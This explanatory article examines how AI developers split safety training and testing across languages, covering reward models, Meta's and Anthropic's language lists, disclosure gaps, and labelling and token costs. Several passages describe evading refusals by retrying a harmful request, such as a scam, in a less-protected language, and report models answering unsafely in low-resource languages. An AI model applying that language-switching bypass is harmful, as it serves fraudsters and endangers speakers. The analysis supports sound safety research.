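# How AI developers divide safety training between languages

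## What safety training is and why languages compete for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a vast collection, much of it gathered from the web. In safety training, which follows, it learns to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. People write to the finished models in a hundred or more languages, but developers do most of the safety training and testing in English and a few other widely used languages. Each additional language needs its own writers, raters and testers, and money spent on them can't be spent on another language.

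### From pretrained model to safe model

A pretrained model has no settled habit of refusing. Asked how to poison a neighbour's dog, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may well be with an answer. To begin changing this, developers collect example replies to many prompts. People write the replies, or a stronger model writes them and people check them. The example reply to the question about the neighbour's dog is a refusal, while the reply to someone who asks which garden plants are dangerous to dogs is a plain list. Developers then train the model to reproduce these replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Every prompt and reply is in some language, so developers start choosing between languages at this step.

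Writing a good reply takes much longer than judging which of two is better, so developers collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its recent models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. These workers have to read the language in question, and often they also have to know the place, since a phrase that is taken as a joke in one town may be a threat in another.

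No developer can keep a person on hand to compare every answer a model might give. The pairs therefore serve to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number as its score. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the reward model's prediction that a rater will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, and when A leads by two points, A's chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula is the same for every language, but the reliability of the scores depends on the pairs used to fit them. A reward model fitted to English pairs will also score an answer in Hausa, though that score may mean very little.

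In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant times the distance between the new model and the old one. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. Someone chooses the prompts for this step too, and so decides which languages it covers.

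Developers also use variants of this method. Direct preference optimisation trains on the preference pairs directly, without a reward model. In constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to supply labels that people would otherwise give. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, their review of 50 studies, that most of these methods still depend on large labelled datasets and plentiful human feedback, which many languages lack.

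In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully to find what the training has missed. The developer turns the failures they find into new example answers or preference pairs. If nobody red-teams in a language, testers won't find the failures specific to it, and the next round of training will contain nothing aimed at them.

Many developers also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts or answers and block harmful ones. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's description of the classifiers on Fable 5, which stop the main model from responding when they detect likely misuse. Classifiers also learn from labelled examples, so they can miss harmful text in a language that those examples leave out.

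The last step is evaluation, which requires two measures. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model's answer does not help with the harm. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. A model that declined everything would score 100% on the first measure and be useless, which is why Anthropic reported both rates for its model Claude Opus 5. Classifiers involve the same trade-off. Those on Fable 5.1 still block some benign requests, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for a wider safety margin. To compare languages, researchers can use the safety gap, which is a model's rate of unsafe answers in a given language minus its rate in English on matched prompts. If a model answers 2% of harmful English prompts unsafely and 7% of the same prompts in Yorùbá, the gap is five percentage points.

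### Text and speakers

Most of this work goes to high-resource languages, which have a lot of digital text and labelled data. Low-resource languages have little of either, however many people speak them. The usual measure of how much text a language has is its share of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in a March 2026 crawl. English has 41%, German and Japanese have a little under 6% each, and no other language on the list reaches 5%.

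In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reported that English accounts for nearly half of all URLs, and that the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. According to a longer World Bank report, 19% of people speak English, but English makes up 45% of URLs and 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

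The speaker numbers and shares in the table come from Burkert and colleagues. The last column is an estimate, made by multiplying the shares by the 2.16 billion pages that Common Crawl collected in October 2026.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | under 600 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | about 2,500 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | about 38 |
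| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | about 12 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | about 1,400 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | about 3 |

Tamil and Basque have roughly a million pages each, though Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Tagalog, with 80 million speakers, has a fifth as many pages as Basque. Burkert and colleagues say this is because the Philippine internet is largely in English.

These shares are rough. Common Crawl assigns each page a primary language with software that recognises 160 languages, so most of the world's several thousand languages have no share. Burkert and colleagues warn that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so Tamil's share may be too low. Common Crawl describes its data as biased towards English. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, counted websites instead of pages and found English on 49.7% of them in June. OBDILCI's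 *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from a research observatory on languages online, estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. A count that credits every site with one language would miss most of those sites' language versions. English's lead depends a good deal on how languages are counted, but Tamil's figure would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred to bring it level with German.

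The number of people who speak Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria, Niger and much of West Africa, is uncertain. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) gives more than 94 million speakers and *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) about 58 million, while *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) counts over 40 million native speakers. The last of these also notes that Hausa is common in the news media but has very little or no labelled data for ordinary language-processing tasks. A language can therefore have text without labels, and safety training needs both.

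Models tend to perform worse in languages with less text. Across the languages of M-GATE, translation quality has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share, though the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with successive models. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on factual questions in English and in Nigerian languages. On questions about Britain and the United States, average accuracy was 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their knowledge in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Accuracy fell least in Nigerian Pidgin, despite it having the fewest Wikipedia articles, because it is close enough to English to benefit from English text.

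A language may count as well resourced partly because companies have already decided to spend money on it. Burkert and colleagues place Korean and Arabic in their top group, even though Czech and Indonesian have more web text, because every major developer gives Korean and Arabic dedicated training and evaluation.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Developers divide safety into policy areas, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and a model with a high average score can still do badly in one of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than a quarter of those about illegal and controlled substances, according to *Section 8*, an online digest of the company's documentation.

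An average score can hide poor results in one language, just as it can hide poor results in one policy area. A careful developer therefore checks each policy area in each language, and every combination needs its own prompts and a grader able to judge the answers. Sixteen policy areas make 112 combinations in seven languages, the number in which Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, and 1,600 in 100 languages.

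Suppose each cell holds 50 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones that look similar, which the developer needs in order to catch over-refusal. Seven languages then require 11,200 prompts, and 100 languages require 160,000. Writers produce the prompts once, but the developer has to run them all again on every new version of the model, and a person or an automated grader has to grade the answers. Multi-turn conversations need a further set. The developer also needs example answers and preference pairs for each cell.

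Machine translation can supply prompts cheaply, and a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) can replace much of the human grading. Unfortunately, both work worst in the languages where they are needed most. Translations are worse for languages with a smaller share of web text, and Burkert and colleagues note that model judges of translation are least reliable in low-resource languages. A developer who wants a sound test in Hausa will probably still have to pay Hausa speakers, and will have to weigh that expense against another few hundred prompts in English.

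### Harm to speakers and misuse through any language

The harm an empty cell causes depends on who is using the model. A student in Kano who has no intention of bypassing its safeguards might tell a chatbot, in Hausa, that there is no reason to go on living. A well-trained model would recognise the danger, answer with care and point the student to people who can help, but one that learned to do this only in English may miss the meaning or make matters worse. This is harm to speakers, meaning harm to the people who use a model in a given language, and it grows with their number. It can also occur outside a crisis. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for humans.

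A fraudster who is fluent in English might ask for help with a scam, get a refusal and try again in another language. The fraudster does not need to speak that language, because software can translate the reply, and the victims may live anywhere. This is misuse through any language, meaning harm caused by someone who picks whichever language is least protected. Such misuse does not depend on how many people speak the language. Deng and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2024, between unintentional and intentional risk.

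If unsafe answers are equally harmful in every language, harm to speakers is roughly the sum of n × u over all languages, where n is the number of people who use a model in a language and u is the rate at which it answers unsafely in that language. Misuse depends on the highest u in any language. Suppose that a model is equally unsafe in Tamil and Basque and that the same fraction of each population uses it. Harm to speakers is then over a hundred times greater in Tamil, so a developer concerned only with that harm would start there. But making Tamil safe would do little to prevent misuse, because the fraudster could use Basque instead.

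A language with many speakers may have few AI users for now. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. A model that barely commands a language can also give a wrongdoer little help in it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that models follow instructions less reliably, as well as less safely, in languages with fewer resources. But this protection comes only from the model's weakness in the language. If the strongest models keep nearly all their knowledge when they work in Hausa or Yorùbá, as *NaijaFacts* found, they can also give a wrongdoer better help in those languages, unless their safety training has kept pace.

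How much of the grid a developer must fill by hand depends on cross-lingual transfer, the effect of training in one language on behaviour in another. Suppose that English training does a fraction t of the work needed in every other language. Training in N languages then costs

1 + (N − 1)(1 − t)

times as much as training in English alone. For 100 languages the multiple is 1 if transfer is complete and 100 if there is none. At t = 0.9 it is about 11, and at t = 0.5 about 50, so even a modest improvement in transfer can be worth more than a large increase in the budget. A single t is of course a simplification, since transfer may work well for German and badly for Hausa, or well for weapons and badly for self-harm. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that safety learned in English does not carry over reliably. And the formula covers training only. Testing does not shrink in the same way, because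 a developer can find out how far a refusal has carried into Hausa only by testing in Hausa.

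## How developers choose which languages to cover

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they trained and tested it. They often name the languages they covered but rarely explain the choice, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from which languages are included and which are missing. Meta, for example, specifies which languages it supports, while Anthropic lets its model answer in any language and tests a sample of them.

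### Meta's supported languages

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with open weights, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run it. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, a page in its catalogue of hosted models, reproduces Meta's model card. Meta intends people to use the model in 12 supported languages. Six come from Europe (English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German and Italian), and the other six are Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tagalog. Meta pretrained Llama 4 on 200 languages, but it classes use in any language beyond these 12 as out of scope, in the same list as uses that break the law. Developers may fine-tune the model for more languages if they comply with the licence, but they are then responsible for making sure that such use is safe.

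Pretraining on an extra language requires little besides text, which web crawlers already collect, but safety training requires writers, raters and testers. Meta's experiments suggested that it could not avoid most of this work by relying on cross-lingual transfer. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper on the previous generation, Meta reports that safety knowledge learned in English did not readily transfer to other languages. It attributed this to the nuance of safety policies and to context specific to each language, and concluded that it had to collect good safety data for every language it supported.

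Meta also found that the mix of safety data between languages made a large difference. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while others needed more of their own. Meta therefore kept adding harmful prompts and borderline ones that deserve an answer, and tracked changes in both unsafe answers and over-refusal. It did not publish its final mix.

Llama 3.1 supported eight languages. Meta warned in the model card that the model might also produce text in languages that did not meet the company's thresholds for safety and helpfulness, which implies that the eight had met them. Llama 4 added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Meta did not mention thresholds in the newer card, so it is only a reasonable guess that these four passed a similar test.

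### A user outside the list

Suppose a clinic in Kano builds a health chatbot on Llama 4 and a patient writes to it in Hausa. Meta's model card links the figure of 200 languages to the company's translation project, No Language Left Behind, which includes Hausa, so the model has probably learned some. Meta also offers a sample system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places before every conversation. The sample lists the 12 supported languages as the ones the model speaks, but it also includes an instruction to reply in whatever language the user writes. Nothing in the software stops the conversation, and the patient will most likely get an answer in Hausa.

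The safety of that answer depends on what has carried over from the languages Meta did train in. The clinic can add Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the card recommends. But Meta built Llama Guard 3, the version it used when evaluating Llama 4, for the eight languages Llama 3.1 supports. Those don't include Hausa, or Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese, which Llama 4 does support.

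If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, Meta can point to its model card, and NVIDIA states that it neither owns the model nor developed it. That leaves responsibility with the clinic, which would have needed Hausa prompts, Hausa-speaking testers and probably some Hausa training data to find the problem beforehand. The patient sees only a chatbot that writes Hausa and has no reason to read a model card.

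Meta's position has some merit. The company can't test every use of a model that strangers run on their own machines, and the clinic knows far more than Meta does about its patients. Stating the limits of its safety work is also better than giving an assurance it can't support. But the clause leaves safety testing to the organisations least able to do it. If 20 organisations build Hausa chatbots, each is supposed to do testing that Meta could have done once for all of them, and many will skip it.

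A list of supported languages also does not prevent misuse in any language. A fraudster who uses Hausa because its safeguards are weak will not stop because Hausa is unsupported.

### Anthropic's seven languages for safety and 42 for ability

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Claude is multilingual and typically replies in the user's language. The company warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but does not mention safety in that warning. Its standard safety test uses single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The prompts include harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

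The harmless response rate was 94.67% on the API, through which other companies build products on Claude, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. The rate of unsafe answers was about 11 times as high on the API. The model is the same, but on claude.ai it has a system prompt with safety instructions. These instructions raised over-refusal only slightly, from zero on the API to 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds in production. It also graded strictly, and many of the answers that failed discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

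A company that builds a Hindi-language product on the API starts from the lower figure unless it writes its own safety instructions. In its discussion of child safety, Anthropic encourages developers to write them. Anthropic therefore also leaves some of the work to whoever deploys the model, but it keeps more control than Meta because it runs Claude on its own systems and can fix a failure for every customer at once.

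Anthropic tested the model's ability in many more languages. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages including Yorùbá, Igbo and Chichewa, Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% correctly on average. On MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, it scored 93.0%. Meta's card for Llama 4 includes translation scores for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. That benchmark tests how well a model handles long documents by giving it a grammar book of the language and asking it to translate.

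The difference in coverage has a lot to do with how people grade these tests. The questions in Global MMLU are multiple choice, so a program can grade Igbo answers by checking the chosen letter. Outside researchers have also already paid for the translations. In a safety test, a person or a model judge has to read a whole answer and decide whether it would help someone cause harm. A high score on exam questions in Igbo is therefore not evidence that a model will recognise a threat in Igbo.

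The cost of running the model does not explain why Anthropic stopped at seven languages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). At that price, the test estimated earlier, with 160,000 prompts across 100 languages, would cost about $6,400 if each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. Some languages need more tokens than English for the same content, which might multiply the cost a few times, but it would still be small for a company of this size. Paying people to write the prompts and check the grades is likely to cost more.

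### What a pooled rate can hide

Anthropic reports these rates for all seven languages together. A pooled rate puts some limit on how bad any one language can be. Let U be the overall rate of unsafe answers and w the share of the test prompts that are in a given language. Even if every unsafe answer came from that language, its own rate u could be no higher than

u = U / w.

The card does not give each language's share of the prompts. If the shares are equal, each w is one seventh, and the highest possible rate of unsafe answers in any one language is 3.3% on claude.ai and 37% on the API. For child safety, where the pooled harmless rate on the API was 99.90%, the limit is 0.7%. The pooled claude.ai figure is therefore fairly reassuring about all seven languages if the prompts are spread evenly. But if only 2% of them were in Hindi, up to 23.5% of the answers in Hindi could be unsafe and the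 pooled figure would be the same.

The real differences are probably much smaller than these limits. *Section 8*, the online digest of Anthropic's documentation, summarizes results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview as showing minimal differences between the same seven languages. Anthropic may have achieved this by training the model in all seven, or English training may have carried over to the other six. If safety carried over from English, it may also have reached Yorùbá to some extent, whereas training in Korean and Russian would give a Yorùbá speaker much less reason for confidence.

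Anthropic does report differences by subject. Fable 5.1's harmless rate on the API was almost two percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5's, and the company attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In its summary of the results for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic again attributes a slightly lower rate mainly to illegal substances. Neither breakdown shows whether the decline was the same in Arabic as in English.

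Anthropic does not name the languages it uses in tests of longer conversations, where a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm over several turns. It does explain how its policy experts specify that user's persona, aims and tactics. These conversations are harder for the model than single prompts. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of the child safety conversations on the API.

Some failures hardly show up in harmless rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 99.75% on single prompts about suicide and self-harm, again for all tested languages combined. Its experts read the model's answers about eating disorders and found that they often referred people to an American helpline that had been out of service since 2023. A grader who checks only whether an answer is kind and points to help could easily miss this. Anthropic changed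 the system prompt on claude.ai to steer the model to a working helpline or local services, and encouraged other developers to make similar changes. Finding the same mistake in Korean or Hindi requires someone who knows which helplines exist in South Korea or India.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra names no language and refers readers to the full system card. It does describe where OpenAI gets its challenging test requests, which suggests how languages get into the tests. Some requests come from real use of earlier models and others from human red-teamers. A sample of real use contains each language roughly in proportion to its traffic. If one conversation in a thousand is in Hausa, a random sample of 5,000 contains about five in Hausa, too few for a reliable measurement. OpenAI may correct for this by adding requests in languages with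 less traffic, but a developer that relied only on data from real use would be dividing its testing by usage without having decided to.

OpenAI also tests each new model against workarounds for its safeguards that testers found in earlier rounds. This is sensible, but it favours languages in which people have already looked for workarounds.

It is harder to find out which languages the red-teamers used. In its system card for GPT-4o (2024), OpenAI reported working with more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They did not necessarily test in every language they spoke, so 45 is at best an upper limit on the number they covered. Meta's red team for Llama 4 included "multilingual content specialists" with experience of particular geographic markets, but the model card does not name the markets. Anthropic reported that, in tests of Fable 5.1's protections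 against cyberattacks, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. It did not state the languages of either set.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) had a separate line for safety across multiple languages. The line gave only the change from the previous model and did not name the languages, so readers could tell whether the average had changed but not how safe the model was in a particular language, such as Thai.

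Developers also mean different things by "support". Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) lists 119 supported languages and dialects, about ten times as many as Meta lists for Llama 4. Alibaba based its claim on pretraining data and on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, while Meta's thresholds for Llama 3.1 also covered safety. A buyer choosing a model for a Swahili product therefore can't infer from the larger number that Qwen3 is safer.

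Cohere, a Canadian developer, has openly explained one choice of languages, although it concerned ability more than safety. Its Aya 101 model covered 101 languages. For Aya 23, released later in 2024, its researchers cut the number to 23 as an experiment, to see how much each language would gain if fewer of them shared the model's limited capacity. Developers face a similar choice when they divide a safety budget, but in that case someone can exploit the languages left out to harm people who speak the ones covered.

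### Which reasons fit the lists

Meta's supported languages and Anthropic's safety test overlap in only four languages.

| | In Anthropic's safety test | Not in Anthropic's safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Llama 4 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi | German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Not supported by Llama 4 | Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | Japanese, Bengali, Czech, Tamil, Yorùbá, Hausa and all others |

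The amount of text on the web explains neither list well. German and Japanese have some of the largest shares of Common Crawl after English, but Anthropic's test includes neither, and Meta leaves out Japanese. Yet Meta supports Tagalog, which has about a hundredth as many pages as Czech. A model probably needs some minimum amount of text to use a language at all, but beyond that, developers seem to choose based on other considerations.

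Developers' choices match the number of speakers a little better. Anthropic tests English, Mandarin, Hindi, Arabic and French, which are among the most widely spoken languages in the world. But it also tests Korean, which has about 80 million speakers, and omits Spanish, which has some 500 million. Meta supports Italian and Thai but not Mandarin or Bengali.

Meta's choice of languages seems to depend more on where people use its products. Facebook has very large audiences in Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam and Thailand, and the list includes the main language of each. Mandarin and Russian are missing, and China and Russia block Facebook. The red team also included specialists in particular markets, which fits this pattern. Meta has moderated posts for many years, so it already had staff who knew what a threat or a scam looks like in those places, and it would have been cheaper to start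 with the languages they spoke. But Bengali is not on the list, even though Bangladesh has tens of millions of Facebook users.

Customers can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic's choices, because it tests in Mandarin and Russian but does not offer Claude in mainland China or Russia. Both languages do have speakers elsewhere, such as Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and Singapore and Russian speakers across Central Asia. Concern about misuse may also play a part. Western governments and AI companies have traced hacking and influence campaigns to China, Russia and North Korea, so a developer worried about such groups might well test in Mandarin, Russian and Korean. But such a developer would probably include Persian too, since the same governments and companies often name Iran.

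The seven languages use six different scripts, with only English and French sharing one. Such a varied sample would suit a test of whether safety training carries over to languages unlike English. It would be reasonable for that test to leave out Spanish and German, since Spanish, for example, would add little to a sample that already includes its close relative French. But the test's purpose would not justify leaving out every language native to sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, because a test of transfer is most informative in languages where a model has seen the least text.

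Habit may also influence which languages developers choose. Anthropic used the same seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, and it reruns its current tests on older models to compare them. Changing the languages would make the new pooled rate hard to compare with earlier ones. A company could avoid this problem by reporting additional languages separately, but as long as it publishes a single pooled rate, it has a reason to keep the same languages.

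No developer has confirmed any of these explanations. Meta's list suggests that its main concern is harm to speakers of the languages, or at least to those who use Meta's products, while Anthropic's sample would suit a company more interested in misuse or in transfer. Both lists could also have started with the languages a few employees happened to speak.

### What developers keep private

Developers' choice of test languages is more visible than how they divide their training data between languages, which is mostly secret. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored companies on what they disclose about their models in its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to the center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic received no point for disclosing the languages in its training data. The company replied that this information was proprietary and pointed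 to its published results on a multilingual exam benchmark. Anthropic also received no point for naming its main sources of human-made data or for publishing its instructions to the people who produce that data.

The index has a further item on whether developers disclose their data workers' pay and protections, and each country where at least a quarter of them live. Anthropic scored zero on this too, although the assessors acknowledged that it had published a good deal about labour protections. Naming the countries would have given a rough guide to the languages the workers could judge. A workforce concentrated in Kenya, for example, could judge answers in English and Swahili but would be of little use for Vietnamese.

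A developer could get a perfect score without disclosing how its preference data is divided between languages. To earn the point for languages, it has to give the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of its training text. If that text resembled Common Crawl, Czech would just qualify and Arabic would not, so the developer could earn the point without mentioning Arabic or Hausa. The item also covers all the text used to build a model, most of which is pretraining data, so the published shares would look the same whether the preference data was almost entirely in English or spread across 50 languages.

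Anthropic says it withholds these details to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Security is a better argument for keeping at least the failure rates private, because a table of unsafe answers by language would show a wrongdoer which language to use. But a wrongdoer can also find a weak language in an afternoon by trying several. A hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot in Hausa can't test its safety properly so easily, and would gain much more from the table than a wrongdoer would.

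In the Llama 3 paper, Meta charted rates of unsafe answers and over-refusal separately for English and the model's other supported languages. But its card for Llama 4 describes the safety tests in general terms and gives no rates for any language.

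## What labelling and red-teaming cost in each language

Developers don't publish what they spend on safety data in each language, so any estimate has to rely on job advertisements and on research projects that report their pay and hours. A developer pays one amount to open a language, however few labels it wants, and a further amount for each label:

C = F + cL.

Here C is the total cost, F the fixed cost, c the unit cost and L the number of usable labels. A label may be a verdict that a prompt is harmful or a choice between two answers. The fixed cost covers finding, testing and training speakers, and adapting the written safety policy to local law and custom. The unit cost is

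c = (k × p × m / 60 + t + q) / y,

where k is the number of people who judge each item, p their hourly pay, m the minutes each judgement takes, t the cost of translating an item and checking the translation, and q the cost of the tokens the model uses. Some items fail the final checks. Dividing by y, the share that survive, spreads the cost of the failures over the rest.

### Pay and minutes

Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, hires freelancers to write prompts and rank answers. Its rates depend heavily on where people live. Outlier's job advertisement *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer* offers up to $5.50 an hour. Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026), also for people in India, offers up to $7.50, while Outlier's *Fluent in Finnish?* offers people in Finland up to $30, although Bengali has over 270 million speakers and Finnish has about five million. English speakers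 in the United States earn $25 on average, according to Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*. Work in a low-resource language is not always badly paid, since an older advertisement, Built In's *Zulu (South Africa) Freelance Writer*, gives an average of $15.

Pay varies even more between research projects. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how people discuss gender in YouTube comments, paid annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asia, paid native speakers $18 an hour. The six who labelled Tamil earned more than three times Outlier's top rate for Tamil speakers in India.

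The time each judgement takes depends mainly on how much the rater has to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took 56 seconds on average to decide which of two answers was less harmful, not counting long pauses. When they also explained their reasons aloud, it took about six minutes in total. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds. At $25 an hour, a 56-second judgement costs 39 cents and a 419-second one costs $2.91. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of 10 to 70 cents per pair for a large set of preference data.

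One rater per prompt is often not enough. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared single ratings with a full panel's verdict. One person agreed with the panel on 76–78% of prompts where AI raters had scored the two answers far apart, but on only about half where the scores were close. The researchers suggest two raters for the easier prompts and three for the rest. They studied American English speakers and left out safety prompts, so the right number of raters for safety labels in Hausa could well be different.

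Agreement was much higher in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset in ten African languages. On average, all three annotators gave the same verdict, safe or unsafe, on 98.8% of prompts. But coordinators had already asked the groups with low agreement to review their labels, which added work. A model had also written the prompts to be either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and borderline prompts would probably divide the annotators more.

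### Why low wages don't make labels cheap

Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, but far fewer of them can do this work. A rater usually has to understand a policy written in English, apply it to Hausa text and be willing to read about violence and abuse. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, researchers hired 50 students from a leading university in the region, all of whom had passed an English test. The researchers checked ten samples labelled by each candidate by hand, and paid even those who failed. They had 15 annotators for Thai but only three for Filipino, so nobody else could give a third opinion if one of the three fell ill or preferred not to read a disturbing passage.

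A developer with no Hausa speakers on its staff can't mark the entry test until it finds someone it trusts to do so. This is why Azime and colleagues appointed a coordinator for each language, who recruited three annotators, reviewed their trial tasks, guided the work and validated the results. Across ten languages, the project needed 30 annotators, ten coordinators, three people to check the annotation as a whole and two administrators. That is one supervisor or administrator for every two annotators, a much higher ratio than a large English-language operation would need.

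Identity checks add to the cost. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. Someone who buys an account registered in Finland may not speak Finnish. A developer whose employees include Finnish speakers would notice quickly, but the same fraud in Wolof could go undetected for months if none of them speak Wolof.

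The written policy also has to be adapted to each place. Nigeria permits the sale of beer, but Kano State bans it, so a rater has to know whether a question in Hausa about where to buy beer is a request for an illegal substance. A developer may not want to enforce some local laws, such as those against homosexuality, and someone has to decide that and write it down. Azime and colleagues began with an English-language safety test and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, then consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa. They settled on ten categories of harm. One of these, ethical and moral risk, came only from an African source.

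A model wrote the scenarios behind the AfriGuard prompts, and native speakers judged whether each was plausible in their country. They approved about 99% or more in nine of the ten groups, but only 85% in Wolof. If a developer discarded the other 15%, each remaining scenario would cost about 18% more.

Azime and colleagues translated the prompts by machine and paid people to correct them. Such checking can cost far more than generating the text. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for building training data in under-resourced languages, assumes that reviewing and correcting one machine-written pair (an instruction and its answer) costs 40 cents. At that rate, checking 50,000 pairs costs $20,000, compared with $45 for the model that writes them. An automatic filter that leaves only 6,000 pairs for people to check cuts the $20,000 to $2,400. This estimate is for general instructions, and a developer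 would have reason to check safety data more carefully. It also doesn't show whether a model trained on corrected translations is as safe as one trained on original text.

### Extra tokens

Model providers charge by the token, and a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, produces many more tokens for the same text in some languages than in others. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) both measured this by comparing translations. Câmara used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Arimbur and colleagues used about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. The table shows how many tokens each language takes per English token, using the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5.

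| Language | Script | Declaration | General sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Latin | 1.28 | – |
| Hausa | Latin | 2.15 | – |
| Yorùbá | Latin | 3.14 | – |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 2.31 | 1.98 |
| Odia | Odia | – | 5.01 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 6.76 | – |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | – | 13.72 |

The two studies agree closely on Hindi and Bengali. Script clearly affects how many tokens a language needs, though Yorùbá needs twice as many as Hindi despite its Latin letters, perhaps because it marks tone with accents that are rare in the text used to build tokenisers. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, isolates the effect of script with Bambara, a Malian language written in two alphabets. Bambara needs 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English when written in Latin letters and 8.92 times as many when written in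 N'Ko. Somide's ratios are per word, so they understate the extra tokens needed by a language that uses more words than English to say the same thing. This may be why Somide's figure for Hausa is only 1.35.

A better tokeniser can remove most of the extra tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that the tokeniser from Sarvam, an Indian developer, uses only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. But a customer can't change the tokeniser of a finished model.

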